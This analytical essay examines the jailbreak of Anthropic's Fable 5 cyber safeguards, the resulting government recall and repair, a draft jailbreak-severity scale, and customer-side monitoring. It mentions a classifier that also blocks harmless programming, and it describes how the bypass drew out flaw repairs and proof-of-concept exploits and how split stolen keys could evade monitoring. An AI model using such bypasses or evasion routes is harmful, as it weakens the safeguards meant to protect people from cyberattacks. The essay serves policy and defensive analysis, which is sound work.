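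Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but outside accounts support them. Moussouris, who according to The Atlantic was not being paid by the company, thought the report described routine defensive work. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. His experience supports the claim that Fable 5's bypass added little, but it also raises concerns about Anthropic's other models.

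An important limit of the comparison is that Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws. Weaker models can find many of those, and may have read about the known ones in training. The result shows that Fable 5's answers about these files gave no uplift, but not what the same request would produce from a file with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 repaired that flaw, the user could find it by comparing the old and new code, which is the kind of discovery Anthropic wants to block.

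A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. Testers would ask Fable 5 to fix the affected files, without mentioning security, and count how many of the flaws it repaired. Anthropic does not describe such a test in its account. A US official said the government ran its own tests but did not give the results.

The exploit code is also less clear-cut than Moussouris suggests. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern centred on "proofs of concept", which are short programs that show a flaw is real. Defenders write them to check repairs, but such a program has to trigger the flaw in unrepaired software, so it is also the beginning of an attack. Anthropic's own table puts writing exploits in the high-risk class. This one answer therefore went beyond the safety margin if judged by the type of task, but not if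 judged by uplift, because every other model tested could write the same code. Anthropic calls it a borderline case.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. According to an official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic had to make more. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the government wanted Anthropic to block this particular technique however strong its other safeguards were.

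The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic does not say which day it was ready, but 18 days passed between the order and the lifting of the controls. Anthropic's 2025 plan for biology allowed 1 to 10 days for a simple adjustment. The engineering probably took less than 18 days, because some of that time was spent waiting for several agencies to approve the changes. But a safety case that depends on government approval for a repair has to include that wait. The delay exposed nobody here because the model was offline.

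The repair may also have done little to hinder attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws. The user therefore gets much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming more often. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would only make the model worse for defenders, and complained in July that the restored model was still slowing them down.

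Withdrawing a model stops misuse very quickly. Anthropic did it less than five hours after receiving the order, and withdrawal works against every jailbreak at once, including unreported ones. But it also stops every honest user, and in June it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. It prevents only harm that attackers could not do with another model. If Anthropic was right about uplift, the recall prevented almost no harm from Amazon's technique. It could have prevented more if somebody secretly had a better jailbreak, though no evidence has emerged that anyone did.

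Companies rely on outsiders to report jailbreaks, and a recall may also affect who reports the next one. A researcher who thinks a minor finding could shut down a product may hesitate to share it, while a rival might be more eager to report it.

The government gave up the licence requirement in exchange for promises. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and address them, tell officials about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a release. One person familiar with the matter had already described the controls to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". In early July, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it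 talked to the government every day.

### Grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4

Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate the severity of Amazon's bypass. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

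An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. Amazon's bypass would look roughly like this:

| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, according to Anthropic; dangerous, according to officials |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Many programs, but few kinds of task |
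| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A simple request, then several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | In the news within days |

If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. This is why Anthropic's hypothetical jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would be CJS-0 today, although the model does the same thing in both cases. For Amazon's bypass, Anthropic and the government disagree only about the first row.

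This rule measures what one company adds to the danger, as the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues does. But if a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of the first company's model may drop to CJS-0, leaving the company with less reason to repair them just as the world becomes more dangerous. The draft measures gain against "publicly deployed" resources and does not specify whether a rival's model counts if people have to jailbreak it first.

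The discoverability axis could also understate the risk. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on it, which makes sense when a trusted researcher holds the technique but not when a state hacking group has already found it. Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic proposes to use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. The draft gives no deadlines, but the idea that each level is several times worse suggests a way to set them. Suppose each level does five times as much harm per day as the one below, and a company wants no jailbreak to do more harm than a CJS-1 jailbreak would do in 100 days:

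| Level | Harm per day (CJS-1 = 1) | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | 1 | 100 days |
| CJS-2 | 5 | 20 days |
| CJS-3 | 25 | 4 days |
| CJS-4 | 125 | 19 hours |

These time limits have to cover both detection and response. A company that takes six days to notice a jailbreak in use has 14 days left to fix it at CJS-2 and has already missed the limit at CJS-3. At CJS-4, a fix that takes days would be too late even if the jailbreak were reported at once, so the company would have to restrict or withdraw the model before repairing it.

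Anthropic's actual commitment is vaguer. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It does not say how long confirmation may take, who decides when the company and the government disagree about a score, or at what level it would withdraw a model. Those were the points in dispute in June, so the draft scale would probably not have prevented the recall.

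### Monitoring without keeping the data

Before June, many business customers had *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic analysed prompts and answers without storing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it stopped offering this for Mythos-class models because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

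Banks, law firms and health companies still found this hard to accept, because many work under rules about who may see their information. Both leading companies looked for a solution. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI was testing in August. It checks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying text.

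Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen access keys. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers therefore have to provide staff to handle the alerts.

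This arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants the thief out as much as Anthropic does. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model or reselling access to people who are, because the flag then goes to someone with no wish to act on it. And if an attacker splits a project between keys stolen from two companies, the pieces end up in separate stores, and the announcement does not explain how the system would connect them.

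The plan also makes weaknesses harder to repair. Anthropic said in June that it needed the retained data to study jailbreaks. If only the customer reads the flagged conversation, they can cancel the stolen key, but Anthropic may not learn how the jailbreak worked unless the customer reports it. Other users would then remain exposed to the same technique.

Before the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The public trial began only in November. For those customers, one of the things the June argument relied on was missing for at least two months. They are mostly large, reputable companies that are unlikely to attack anyone themselves, but Anthropic said in its announcement that the theft of such companies' keys is hard to detect without monitoring their traffic.

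### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic made a change in August that cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85%, though the model still blocked virology and toxicology work with dangerous uses.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Its system card describes Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models Anthropic had released, so the same safeguards would now be restricting greater hacking ability.

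Fable 5.1 may also be easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used automated attacks to seek harmful answers on thousands of subjects. Fable 5 resisted them better than Opus 4.8 did, but Fable 5.1 did worse than either. Part of the difference could come from the attacks, because Franco used a newer model to write those aimed at Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's weaknesses were mostly in areas such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. Attacks seeking exploits or ransomware almost never succeeded against either Fable model, which supports Anthropic's claim about the dangers it cares most about. Still, a company cannot assume that a safety case written for one version holds for the next.

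The 30-day rule now also covers Fable 5.2, with the same exception for eligible companies. No universal jailbreak of any Fable model appears to have become public by early December 2026, and Anthropic's September report on misuse found no malicious hacking with Fable models. The lack of a public jailbreak is only moderately reassuring, because UK AISI was already partway to a universal jailbreak in June, and testers who work with Anthropic normally give it time to fix problems before they publish.
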